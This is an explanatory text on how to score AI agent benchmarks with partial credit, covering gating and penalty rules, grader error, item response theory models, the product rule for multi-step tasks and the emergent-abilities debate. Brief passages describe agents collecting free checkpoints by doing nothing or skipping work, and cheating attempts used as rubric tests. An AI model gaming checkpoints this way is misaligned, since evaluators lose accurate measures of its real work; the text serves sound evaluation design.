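Gate-then-average comes from *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web-search tasks. It allows partial scores only where partial work is useful. In one task, the agent has to find five pieces of furniture within a budget. Each piece earns separate credit, because a shopper can use four suitable pieces even if the fifth is wrong. Every condition on a piece is critical, because a wardrobe that meets only most of them is unsuitable, so an agent that gets one piece wrong loses a fifth of the credit for furniture. The budget is critical for the whole list, so an agent that exceeds it loses all of that credit. *Mind2Web 2* also has sequential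 requirements, where an agent that fails an early one gets no credit for the later ones. For example, if the agent has to find a paper and then its first author's email address, an address from the wrong paper earns nothing.

Under this rule, passing a critical requirement earns no credit by itself. A travel assistant that chose and paid for the right flight and then stopped would score 0, the same as one that did nothing. The rule makes sense for a requirement like staying within budget, which an agent can meet by buying nothing, but it fits poorly when the critical requirements are the main work, as in the travel example.

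Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, found the rule too harsh for their 120 PowerPoint tasks. In one of them, an agent added the circle that the user had asked for, but put it in the wrong place and did not update the rest of the diagram. Gate-then-average would have given it 0. Gandhi and colleagues wanted to reward such progress and replaced the gate with a penalty:

score = max(0, critical average − 0.3 × (1 − ordinary average)).

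Failing ordinary requirements can now lower the score by at most 0.3, and meeting critical requirements earns proportional credit. But this rule would work badly for the furniture task. If the budget were the only critical requirement, an agent that chose no furniture would stay within it and score 0.7. Which rule to use depends on whether the critical requirements are limits on the work or the main part of it.

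*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separates these two meanings. Its 100 programming tasks have *gates*, which are conditions a project's maintainer would never compromise on, such as leaving the existing tests untouched. Failing a gate gives a score of 0. The tasks also have *blockers*, which are essential properties of the change itself, and failing one caps the score, for example at 0.60. Everything else goes into a weighted sum. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which describes a tool for finding failures in agents' logs, uses the lower of the weighted average and the lowest critical score.

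The next table applies these rules to the travel example, with equal weights and with C1 and C2 as blockers. The last column is for an assistant that buys the right ticket and then stops.

| Rule | Run 1 | Run 2 (no ticket) | Ticket only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate-then-average | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of up to 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sum with a cap of 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Lower of average and lowest critical score | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

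Under the cap, a run without a ticket scores higher than one with a ticket. A lower cap or a heavier weight on payment would fix that, but the designer has to try some examples to notice the problem. The last rule produces the most sensible order here, though it gives no credit to an assistant that gets halfway through the critical work.

Vrdoljak and colleagues favor partial credit mainly because it separates models that rarely finish a job. With pass-or-fail scoring, four of the seven models they tested would score between 1% and 4%. With partial credit, these four score between 32% and 40%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly leads the other three. The wider spread is useful only if the checkpoints measure the intended ability.

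*CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps gate-then-average scoring for browser tasks that span several websites, and uses a language model to decide which requirements are critical. In tests on 198 tasks in late 2025, the browser agent Comet averaged 48% partial credit but fully completed only 6% of the tasks, while another agent, Manus, averaged 23% and completed 8%. The agents' completion counts differ by only about four tasks, too few to rank them, and whether partial credit predicts full success is a separate question. Graduate students with an hour per task averaged 35% and completed 10%. Xu and colleagues found that people usually failed because they left out one requirement in a long task, not because they couldn't do the steps. If the missing requirement is critical, a gate can reduce the score to zero.

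### Reaching the goal by an unlisted route

Designers often take checkpoints from one known solution. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepRed, a set of ten computer-security challenges scored by simply adding up the checkpoints reached. The checkpoints come from published solutions and record results, such as recovering a password, without requiring a particular tool. Each challenge's list follows a single route. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no other routes in the runs they graded by hand, but they acknowledge that a published solution may describe only one of several. They write that a challenge with several routes needs a separate list of checkpoints for each.

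Suppose the first checkpoint for the travel assistant is "search the airlines' websites". The assistant instead discovers that the traveller's employer has a booking service, which finds and books the right flight on request. The traveller has a ticket, but the assistant scores 0 under the rule that stops at the first miss, because it never searched the airlines' websites.

The designer can write a separate list of checkpoints for each route, grade a run on every list, and keep the highest score. This works only for routes that somebody has thought of. Scoring the end result is more general. Gandhi and colleagues compare the original PowerPoint file with the edited one, so any sequence of actions that produces the right slides earns full credit. But an agent that did most of the work and saved nothing gets no credit.

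Qin and colleagues combine official test results with a grader's reading of the run's log. A language model writes each checklist from the task's instructions and official test. It doesn't see a reference solution, because that would favour one way of doing the task, and the requirements have to apply to any valid approach. If a run passes the official test, a program marks as met every requirement the test covers, even if the grader concluded otherwise from the log.

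Some benchmarks measure how an agent reaches an answer as well as the answer itself. CAP tests whether agents can operate complicated web pages, for example by dragging a slider or reading a chart. Xu and colleagues therefore make these operations critical, so an agent that guesses the answer or jumps straight to the right page fails by design. This is reasonable for measuring skill with web pages, but it means that CAP's success rate doesn't measure the share of tasks in which a user would have got a usable answer.

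### Graders that make mistakes

Grading one attempt at a PaperBench task can take an expert tens of hours. Starace and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, which cost about $66 per attempt. Its grades had an F1 score of 0.83 against human grades. F1 combines the share of requirements passed by the grader that were actually met with the share of met requirements that the grader passed. A perfect grader scores 1, and random grading scored 0.49. In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) also got 0.83 from their best grader of security work. They found that grading models with similar overall scores struggled with different types of requirement, so a designer should check a grader on each type separately.

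*Mind2Web 2* reports much better results. A person repeated 720 of the automatic grader's checks and disagreed with 35 of them. On a second look, the person had been wrong in 27 cases and the grader in seven, and in the last case two sources contradicted each other. The grader's error rate was therefore about 1%, although nobody re-examined the checks on which the two agreed, so any shared mistakes would have gone unnoticed. The person's 27 mistakes also show that human grades are not a perfect standard.

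When one model summarises a log and another grades the summary, how well the grades agree with people's can depend on which model writes the summary. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used this method on long logs and measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, kappa was 0.72 when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the summaries and −0.26 when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote them. A designer who had tested the grader only on good summaries would have missed this problem.

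Gates magnify grading mistakes. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 5% of the requirements a run has met, and its mistakes are independent. Under a plain sum, a perfect run would still average 0.95. If ten requirements were critical, the run would pass the gate only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and would otherwise score 0. With an error rate of 1%, it would pass 90% of the time. So a program should check the critical requirements wherever possible. Vrdoljak and colleagues grade 90 of their 100 tasks entirely by program, and the criteria they leave to a language model carry less than 1% of the benchmark's total weight.

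### When the evidence is missing

A grader that has to answer yes or no will sometimes guess. Qin and colleagues add a third answer, *abstain*, for cases where the log does not contain enough evidence. An agent's own claim to have done something doesn't count. The score leaves the abstentions out:

score = yes / (yes + no).

They also report *coverage*, the share of requirements that the grader could decide. Suppose the grader marks four of ten requirements yes and one no, and abstains on the other five. The score is 0.8 and the coverage is 50%. Counting the abstentions as failures would give 0.4. The real share of requirements met could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, and a designer could report that range as well. Without the coverage, the score can be very misleading, because a run with one yes and nine abstentions scores 1.

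Qin and colleagues tried counting abstentions as failures but rejected the change because it treats information missing from the log as a mistake by the agent. They rejected it even though it increased the average gap between runs that passed the official test and runs that failed it from 0.34 to 0.45.

Letting the grader abstain does not make up for evidence missing from the log. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the grader abstained on 42% of requirements. Qin and colleagues paired a successful run with an unsuccessful run at the same repair, and in 58 of 74 pairs both runs got the same score. Only the official tests distinguished the runs in those pairs, so Qin and colleagues also report a version of the score that includes the official result as one extra requirement. A run that meets all nine requirements on its checklist but fails the official test gets 9/10, or 0.9.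 The deduction shrinks as the checklist gets longer, so a failed run that meets every other requirement would get 0.8 with four requirements and 0.94 with 15.

They also tested whether the grader was using the evidence. For 218 requirements that it had marked as met, they replaced the decisive detail in the log with a plausible wrong value. The grader changed its answer to no in 73.5% of cases, abstained in nearly 5%, and still accepted the requirement in the remaining 22%. Any designer with an AI grader can easily run this test.

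### Systems that collect easy checkpoints

An agent can get a respectable score from the easiest parts of a job. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scored 43.4% on a version of PaperBench that grades only the written code, and 24.4% on the full benchmark, where the code also has to run and produce the right results. The correlation between its two scores was only 0.48. Reporting separate scores for writing the code, running it and getting the right results would show whether an agent had replicated half of the papers or written half of the code for all of them.

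An agent can pass some checkpoints without doing any work, such as "leave the other slides unchanged". If eight of the 20 checkpoints are like this, an agent that does nothing scores 0.4. *MBABench-2.0* predicts that criteria an agent can meet just by preserving existing material will separate strong agents from weak ones less well. These requirements still matter, since an agent that ruins the other slides has done harm, but they should only lower a score, never raise it. Gandhi and colleagues' penalty works this way as long as the designer classes these requirements as ordinary rather than critical, because an agent that does none of the critical work then gets 0, however many slides it leaves alone.

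### Trying the rubric on known attempts

The simplest way to find these problems is to score attempts whose quality the designer already knows. Vrdoljak and colleagues do this before they release a task. The reference solution must score 1. The untouched program and a version that only adds a comment must both score 0 and fail every criterion, which rules out free points. Nearly half of the tasks have further test attempts. A different valid solution that must pass is included in 35 tasks, a cheating attempt that must fail in 30, and a lazy or unchanged attempt that must score low in 42.

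Gandhi and colleagues also tested the middle of the scale. They asked people to produce attempts at four levels of progress on 30 tasks, then checked how often the rubric's score fell in the intended range.

| Intended progress | Expected score | Scores in that range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| Some | above 0, below 0.5 | 44% |
| Significant | 0.5 or more, below 1 | 62% |
| Complete | 1 | 89% |

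The rubrics were accurate for work that was finished or not started, but much less accurate in between, where partial credit is supposed to help. Many of the errors put an attempt on the wrong side of 0.5. Gandhi and colleagues fixed the faults they found before testing any agents, so the final rubrics are probably somewhat better. Even so, a difference between 0.4 and 0.6 on a single task is weak evidence that one agent got further than another.

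## Modelling steps completed out of order

Suppose one travel assistant finds the right direct flight but fails to book it, and another does the same for a trip with three connections. Each has reached one of two checkpoints, so counting checkpoints gives them the same score, although the second task was harder. A statistical model can separate them by estimating how hard each task is from the results of all the systems that attempted it. It then places systems and tasks on one scale, with a margin of error for each.

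The gain is smaller if every system attempts the same tasks. The partial credit model, the simplest model below, then gives equal ability estimates to systems with equal checkpoint totals, so it ranks systems the same way a plain count does.

### Three models for the same scores

Take a task with two checkpoints, finding the flight and booking it, so that the score is 0, 1 or 2. Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, extended the Rasch model to scores like these. In the *partial credit model*,

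P(score = x) ∝ exp[(θ − δ₁) + … + (θ − δₓ)],

where θ is the system's ability and δₖ is the value of step k, usually called its difficulty. A score of 0 has a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the probabilities. Scores of k and k − 1 are equally likely when θ = δₖ.

If the step values are 1 and −1 and the system's ability is 0, the weights for scores of 0, 1 and 2 are 1, e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and e⁰ = 1. The probabilities of these scores are therefore about 42%, 16% and 42%.

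Fumiko Samejima's *graded response model* (1969) asks instead how likely a system is to score at least x:

P(score ≥ x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₓ))),

where a describes how sharply the task separates weaker systems from stronger ones. The chance of scoring exactly 1 is the chance of scoring at least 1 minus the chance of scoring 2. As Penfield (2014) explains in *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models*, this difference cannot be negative, so the values b₁ and b₂ have to be in ascending order.

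In the *sequential model*, a system can attempt a step only after passing the one before. If p₁ is the chance of passing the first step and p₂ the chance of passing the second on reaching it, then

P(0) = 1 − p₁, P(1) = p₁(1 − p₂), P(2) = p₁p₂.

Each p follows the Rasch formula with its own difficulty. The next table shows the values that produce 42%, 16% and 42% at an ability of 0 in each model (with a = 1 in the graded response model).

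| Model | Meaning of the value for step x | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | ability at which scores of x and x − 1 are equally likely | 1 | −1 |
| Graded response | ability at which half of attempts score at least x | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| Sequential | ability at which half of the attempts that reach step x pass it | −0.31 | −1 |

If systems do have to find the flight before booking it, 58% of attempts pass the first step and 73% of those pass the second, so neither step is hard. A designer who read the partial credit value of 1 as the difficulty of finding the flight would expect only 27% of attempts to find it.

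Verhelst and Verstralen (2008), in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, show how wrong this misreading can be. In their example, pupils add two numbers, divide the result and then take a square root. In a second version, the last step is instead an integral that almost nobody can solve. In both versions 10% of pupils score 0 and 45% score 1, so half of those who reach the division pass it. But changing the third step changes the partial credit value for the division, which is 1.1 above the pupils' ability in the square-root version and equal to their ability in the integral version.

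The partial credit, graded response and sequential models all use a single score per task, which does not record which checkpoints a system passed. If a system fails the first of three checkpoints and passes the other two, it scores 2 under the partial credit and graded response models, the same as a system that fails only the last. Under the sequential model it has to score 0. None of these models can therefore test whether the checkpoints come in the order the designer claimed. To test that, the designer has to grade every checkpoint, including those after a failure, and record each result separately.

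### The dispute over reversed step values

With step values of 1 and −1, a score of 1 is more likely than 0 only if ability is above 1, and more likely than 2 only if ability is below −1. No system can meet both conditions, so a score of 1 is never the most likely. If the step values were −1 and 1, a system with an ability of 0 would get a score of 1 in 58% of attempts.

Test theorists have argued since about 1980 over whether reversed values, or "disordered thresholds", show that a scale is faulty. Andrich (1996), in *Category Ordering and their Utility*, argues that they do. He treats the step values as boundaries between neighbouring scores and expects each score in turn to become the most likely as ability rises. In his example, a five-category scale has step values of 0.2, −0.9, 0.9 and −0.2. Merging the second category with the third and the fourth with the fifth gives ordered values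 of −0.1 and 0.1, and Andrich concludes that only three categories were working.

The argument behind this goes back to Guttman. *Ordered Categories, Disordered Thresholds* (2014) explains it with a judge who gives essays one of five grades. The grade stands for four yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the essay deserves more than a pass, and a single grade makes sense only if those decisions fit a Guttman scale. Andrich takes reversed threshold values as a sign that something in the data conflicts with this requirement.

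Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012) reply in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy* that if the data fit the model, higher scores go with higher ability, whatever the order of the step values. The formula supports this, because the odds of scoring 2 rather than 1 are exp(θ − δ₂), which rise with ability for any δ₂. Like Masters, they interpret reversed step values as a sign that few test-takers get a particular score.

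*Ordered Categories, Disordered Thresholds* uses a hypothetical baseball example in which a batter scores from 0 to 4 by the number of bases reached, and a team reaches exactly three bases 1% of the time and four bases 3% of the time. Nobody reaches the fourth base without touching the third, so the order of the scores is clear, yet data like these typically give reversed threshold values. This happens because four-base hits depend on power and three-base hits on speed. Adams and colleagues are right that the reversal doesn't mean the scores are in the wrong order. But Andrich's advice to look for a cause is also useful, because the single score was mixing two abilities.

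On Andrich's view, a benchmark designer should review the task and rewrite, merge or drop checkpoints until the values are in order. On the other view, the designer can leave the task alone unless the benchmark needs more systems to get the middle score.

 

Which advice to follow depends on how the benchmark uses the middle score. If the score is used only to estimate ability, the designer should keep it. Winsteps' *Andrich Thresholds*, a help page for a Rasch analysis program, notes that reversed values do not worsen the data's fit to the model and that merging scores makes the estimates less precise. If the benchmark publishes the middle score as a level, such as "can partly book travel", Andrich's objection applies, because that level is never the most likely result, whatever the system's ability.

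A designer who merges scores for publication should still fit the model to the original ones. In simulations reported in *Collapsing or Not?* (Quan and Wang, 2025), merging a rarely used score with its neighbour biased the estimated step values under the generalized partial credit model, which adds a separate sharpness for each task, but not under the graded response model. Ability estimates hardly changed under either model. However, the graded response model's step values are always in order (Linacre, 2001, *Category, Step and Threshold*), so their order is no evidence that the scale works.

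Small samples can produce reversals by chance. If 20 systems of equal ability score 0, 1 and 2 in groups of eight, four and eight, the estimated step values are 0.7 and −0.7. The 95% interval for the gap of 1.4 runs from about −0.8 to 3.6, and a negative gap would mean the steps are in the normal order. Middle scores can also be scarce without a reversal. If half the systems have an ability of −4 and half an ability of 4, only about 5% will score 1 even when the step values are −1 and 1.

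### Why ten checkpoints are worth less than ten tasks

Step values for checkpoints are often reversed because attempts tend to pass or fail the checkpoints together. Verhelst and Verstralen show that if two checkpoints each follow the Rasch model and are independent once ability is fixed, the second step value must exceed the first by at least ln 4, or about 1.39. If the checkpoints in the flight example met these conditions, at least half of the attempts would score 1, rather than 16%. Step values of 0 and 1 are in the normal order but still too close together for independent checkpoints. In a small sample, the estimated gap can fall below ln 4 by chance, so they also provide a significance test.

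This dependence makes a long list of checkpoints less informative than it looks. Suppose each task has ten checkpoints, and a system misreads one task in five and fails all ten. When it understands the task, it passes each checkpoint 90% of the time, so it averages 72% overall. Ten tasks give 100 results. Treating those results as independent gives a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, but the correct value is about 12, because one misreading causes ten failures. Each task provides about as much information as 1.5 independent checkpoints.

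Testlet models correct for dependence between checkpoints in the same task. A *testlet* is a group of items that share material, such as questions about one passage or checkpoints in one task. One approach adds up the checkpoint scores in each task and fits the partial credit model to the sums. Verhelst and Verstralen prove that the step values then account for the dependence within a task, even if the designer doesn't know which checkpoints depend on which. Results on different tasks still have to be independent once ability is fixed, so a task that gives away the answer to another would violate the model's assumptions.

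The other approach keeps the checkpoints separate and adds a term for each system on each task:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b + γ))),

where b is the checkpoint's difficulty and γ is how much better or worse the system does on that task than its ability predicts. A misreading makes γ strongly negative for all ten checkpoints, so the model counts it as one piece of bad luck. The more γ varies, the less each extra checkpoint adds.

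In a two-item example, Verhelst and Verstralen found that positive dependence made the test more precise at some ability levels and less precise at others. Precision can increase when a small gain in ability lets a system pass both items at once, but a random misreading does not increase it.

### Scores between 0 and 1

Some scores are fractions with no obvious steps, such as the probability that a language model assigns to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, November 2026) models these probabilities and combines them with right-or-wrong results, because some developers do not disclose probabilities.

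Their method assumes that both kinds of result have the same average, μ, which rises with ability along an S-shaped curve. It then chooses abilities and item properties to minimise the sum of

−[q log μ + (1 − q) log(1 − μ)],

where q is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, or the probability itself. This is the usual formula for right-or-wrong data with fractions allowed. It requires the average to be correct but makes no assumption about how the fractions spread around it.

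In simulations that started with 100 systems scored right or wrong, adding 50 systems whose results were probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 scored right or wrong. Adding a few right-or-wrong systems to a set with probabilities could make the estimates worse, because the method gives the noisier right-or-wrong results equal weight.

Takayama and Shimizu then applied the method to 6,544 model entries on MMLU, of which 22 had both kinds of result. For those 22, the right-or-wrong results tended to give higher abilities, so the assumption of a common average failed. A model that assigns 60% to the correct option on every question averages 0.6 as a probability but answers every question correctly if it picks the most likely option. When they converted the probabilities into picks, most of the overall gap in accuracy disappeared, but differences remained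 for individual models and subjects.

A rubric score of 0.6 is yet another kind of number, and Takayama and Shimizu's framework does not cover scores for generated answers. A designer could put such a score into the formula, but would first have to check that average rubric scores follow the assumed curve. The method also does not distinguish a task on which every system scores 0.5 from one on which half score 0 and half score 1. The partial credit model would give those two tasks very different step values.

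### Choosing a model

Penfield recommends considering how test-takers produce their answers, the sample size and the fit to the data. Quan and Wang warn against fitting several models and keeping whichever fits best, because the values mean different things in each. A designer can combine the two by choosing from the way the task works and then checking the fit:

- **Too few systems for a model.** Penfield reports stable partial credit estimates from about 300 test-takers, and asking one system the same questions again does not add a test-taker. With 20 systems, report the average task score and calculate its margin of error from the differences between whole tasks.
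- **Later steps are impossible without earlier ones.** Use the sequential model, for example when a system cannot pay before it has chosen a flight.
- **Systems can pass the checkpoints in any order, and only the number matters.** Add them up within each task and use the partial credit model.
- **A grader gives one overall grade, such as poor, fair or good.** Use the graded response model.
- **The score is a fraction with no countable steps.** Consider the fractional-response method, after checking that the average score rises with ability as the method assumes.
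- **The designer needs to know which checkpoints systems pass.** Model the checkpoints as separate items, with the extra term γ for each task. This is the right choice for testing a prerequisite or an order reversal, and for checkpoints that recur across many tasks, such as filling in a form. If the checkpoints draw on different skills, a single ability θ is not enough, and the designer needs a model with several.

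## Inferring a whole skill from partial evidence

One travel assistant passes separate tests of searching, comparing and paying, but nobody has asked it to book a whole trip. Another has booked a trip in one of five attempts. Each has shown part of the skill, and whether to treat it as able to book travel depends on how errors are related across steps or attempts.

### The product rule

Suppose a task has *n* steps and the system has to get all of them right. Its chance of success is

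P(whole task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all earlier steps).

This always holds. If passing one step does not change the chance of passing the others, the errors are *independent*, and a tester can multiply success rates from separate tests of each step. When every step has the same success rate *p*, the formula becomes

P(whole task) = pⁿ.

On a ten-step task, a success rate of 0.90 per step gives a success rate of 0.90¹⁰, or 35%, for the whole task, and 0.99 per step gives 90%. A gain of nine points per step therefore adds 55 points on the whole task.

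*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges the rule to calculate the number of steps *n* a model can complete at a chosen success rate *s*. If the model's step accuracy *p* is constant, its errors are independent and it never corrects itself, then n = ln s / ln p. At a success rate of 50%, a model with a step accuracy of 0.90 can complete about 7 steps, one with 0.99 about 69, and one with 0.999 about 693. The last two models would score almost the same on a benchmark of single-step questions.

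### Correlated errors and recovery

Errors in different steps are often not independent, because a single misreading can make every step fail. Suppose a system passes each of ten steps in 90% of runs. If all ten steps fail in the same runs, it completes the task 90% of the time. If no two steps fail in the same run, every run contains a failure and the system never completes the task. The step pass rates alone are therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 90%. If the system passes each step in 99% of runs, the range narrows to between 90% and 99%, so the assumption of independence matters far less when the steps are reliable.

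Recovering from errors also raises the completion rate. Suppose a system passes each step 90% of the time, detects half of its failures and retries those steps once. Its effective pass rate per step is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.945, so it completes 57% of ten-step tasks instead of 35%. If it detected every failure, its effective pass rate would be 0.99 and it would complete 90% of them.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, compared the product rule with real results. They gave 19 models jobs in simulated business software, first as single subtasks and then in chains of up to 20. The models passed 93% of the single subtasks. Multiplying each model's own rates predicted that they would pass 41% of the 20-step chains, but they passed 74%. (The figure is 61% with the two groups of chains that Wan and colleagues set aside because no model passed many of them.)

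Part of that gap comes from the grading. A chain passes if the last subtask and the earlier results it depends on are correct, so a model can skip some of the work. Successful runs made a median of 14 calls to the software for 20 subtasks. Wan and colleagues think the rest of the gap comes from correlated errors, since a model that handles the early part of a job well tends to handle the later part well too, but they did not separate the two effects. An estimate that treats every step as equally risky would also miss where the failures occurred. In 77% of the failed runs, the model left the software in the right state and got only the final report wrong, and nearly all of those failures came from two of the nine simulated businesses.

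### The dispute over emergent abilities

The product rule also explains much of an older argument about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. In 2022, some 450 researchers published BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reports that scores on most tasks rose smoothly as models got larger, but scores on others stayed near zero and then jumped.

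Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a set of short sums, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If abilities arrive this way, testing today's model is little help in predicting what the next one can do.

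Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. An answer to a long sum earns credit only if every digit is right, so its score follows the product rule. The next table shows four imaginary models, from smallest to largest.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Five digits all right | Ten digits all right |
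|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

The first column rises steadily, while the last stays near zero for two models and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a true success rate of 1% will score zero on 100 items more than a third of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two kinds of arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-bench appeared under just two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice score. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench results use those two measures.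 The arithmetic experiment is stronger evidence because it rescored the same outputs.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They wrote that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual progress, but objected that jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. With two options, when a model raises the probability of the right one from 49% to 51%, its answer changes from wrong to right. They rescored one model family with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, and its jumps disappeared.

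*AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an announcement from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presented the result as showing that language models are not greater than the sum of their parts. Schaeffer and colleagues were more careful in the paper itself, writing that some reported emergent abilities appeared to be artefacts but that they did not rule out such abilities in models.

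Several replies found jumps that survive a change of measure:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On two collections of exam questions, accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after prediction error fell below a certain point.
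- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on models trained to add, which differed only in their random starting values. Their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, so a threshold in the scoring could not be the whole explanation.
- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same time.
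- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks such as modular arithmetic where jumps remain. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to count jumps. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the formula's threshold.

Researchers also disagree about what the models have gained. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes Lu and colleagues' finding that the supposed new abilities come from a mix of memory, knowledge of language and learning a task from examples in the prompt.

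*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the sudden appearance of abilities contested, but researchers have made more progress on predicting performance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment in which continuous measures made scores on five well-known benchmarks over 80% predictable from 0.01% of the computing power. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best score models could reach with a given amount of training computation. Limits fitted to older models held up well for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, but the limit on mathematical reasoning kept rising.

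The evidence suggests that all-or-nothing scoring created many of the reported jumps, but that some sudden changes are real. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes testing a jump by also scoring the same models with a continuous measure and checking whether it remains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump also appears with different prompts and subsets of the data.

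All-or-nothing scoring is still valid. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and someone who relies on the answer does see a jump from useless to useful. A designer who wants warning of that jump should also record the success rate on each step.

### Having the parts and failing to combine them

Separate tests can also make a system look better than it is. A *two-hop* question needs two facts in a row, such as who wrote a book and where that person was born. The *compositionality gap* is the percentage of two-hop questions a model gets wrong, counting only those whose two parts it answers correctly on their own. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports that this gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters. The reasoning models of the time, which work through a problem in writing before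 answering, did not always close the gap either.

If a model is unreliable on the separate parts of a question, it can score lower on the combined question even when combining them adds no difficulty. Suppose a model gets each of two parts right in 80% of attempts, and a tester picks a question where it passed both parts once. To answer the combined question, the model has to get both parts right again, which happens 64% of the time, so the gap would be 36 percentage points. The designer should test the separate parts several times and keep only the questions where the model passes them consistently.

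*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes a better-controlled experiment. The researchers taught small models separate operations on strings of digits, such as moving the first digit to the end or swapping neighbouring digits. They also taught some of the models separate edits to a record. Each skill was a small block of learned input, and the model itself did not change. Average success rates were at most 7.6% when a model had to apply two skills in one call, but 88% to 100% when it applied the first skill, wrote down the result and applied the second in another call.

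The skills were not interchangeable either. In a follow-up on two models, the researchers retrained each skill alongside particular partners, and the median success rate in one call rose to 98% and 95%. When they replaced the partners with separately trained versions of the same operations, success with the pair fell to 13% and 0.5%, even though every replacement scored at least 90% alone.

These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the second call gave them extra computation as well as a written intermediate result. An agent that writes out its steps is closer to the two-call condition, where the models did well. Still, the experiment shows that passing each part, even reliably, is not evidence of passing the whole. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found a related problem in open models, which could do worse on the combined task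 when shown examples of the simple tasks.

Sometimes a system completes the first step of a task in a way that prevents it from completing the next. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which describes a robot system, notes that a grip good enough to fetch a bottle may not work for pouring from it. A test that ended when the robot had the bottle would pass the grip whether or not the robot could pour with it.

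A designer can find out where a combination of skills fails by testing the second step in three ways. Suppose a travel assistant must search for flights and then pick the cheapest. The designer first gives it a correct list of flights, then gives it the list it found in an earlier search, and finally has it do both steps without a break. If it fails only in the second and third tests, its search results are the likely problem. If it fails only in the third, it has both skills but can't yet use them together.

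### Success in some attempts

A system may also complete the whole task in some attempts and fail in others. If its success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, then over *k* attempts

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and P(success every time) = pᵏ.

Pass@k is the chance that a system succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. For a system with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, pass@5 is 83% and pass^5 is 0.2%.

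| Question | Figure to use | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Will it work for someone who tries once? | success rate per attempt | 30% |
| Can someone who is able to recognise a success get one in five tries? | at least one in five | 83% |
| Can a company leave it to do the job five times without checking? | five in five | 0.2% |

The second figure is useful only if failures do little harm and somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. An assistant that buys four wrong tickets before the right one has not done the job. Guessing also inflates the figure, because a system that picks at random among four options has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts.

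An average score over many tasks is not enough to calculate the share of tasks a system passes at least once in five attempts, or the share it passes all five times. An average of 30% could mean that the system has a 30% chance of passing each task, or that it always passes 30% of the tasks and never passes the rest. Both shares would be 30% in the second case but not in the first.

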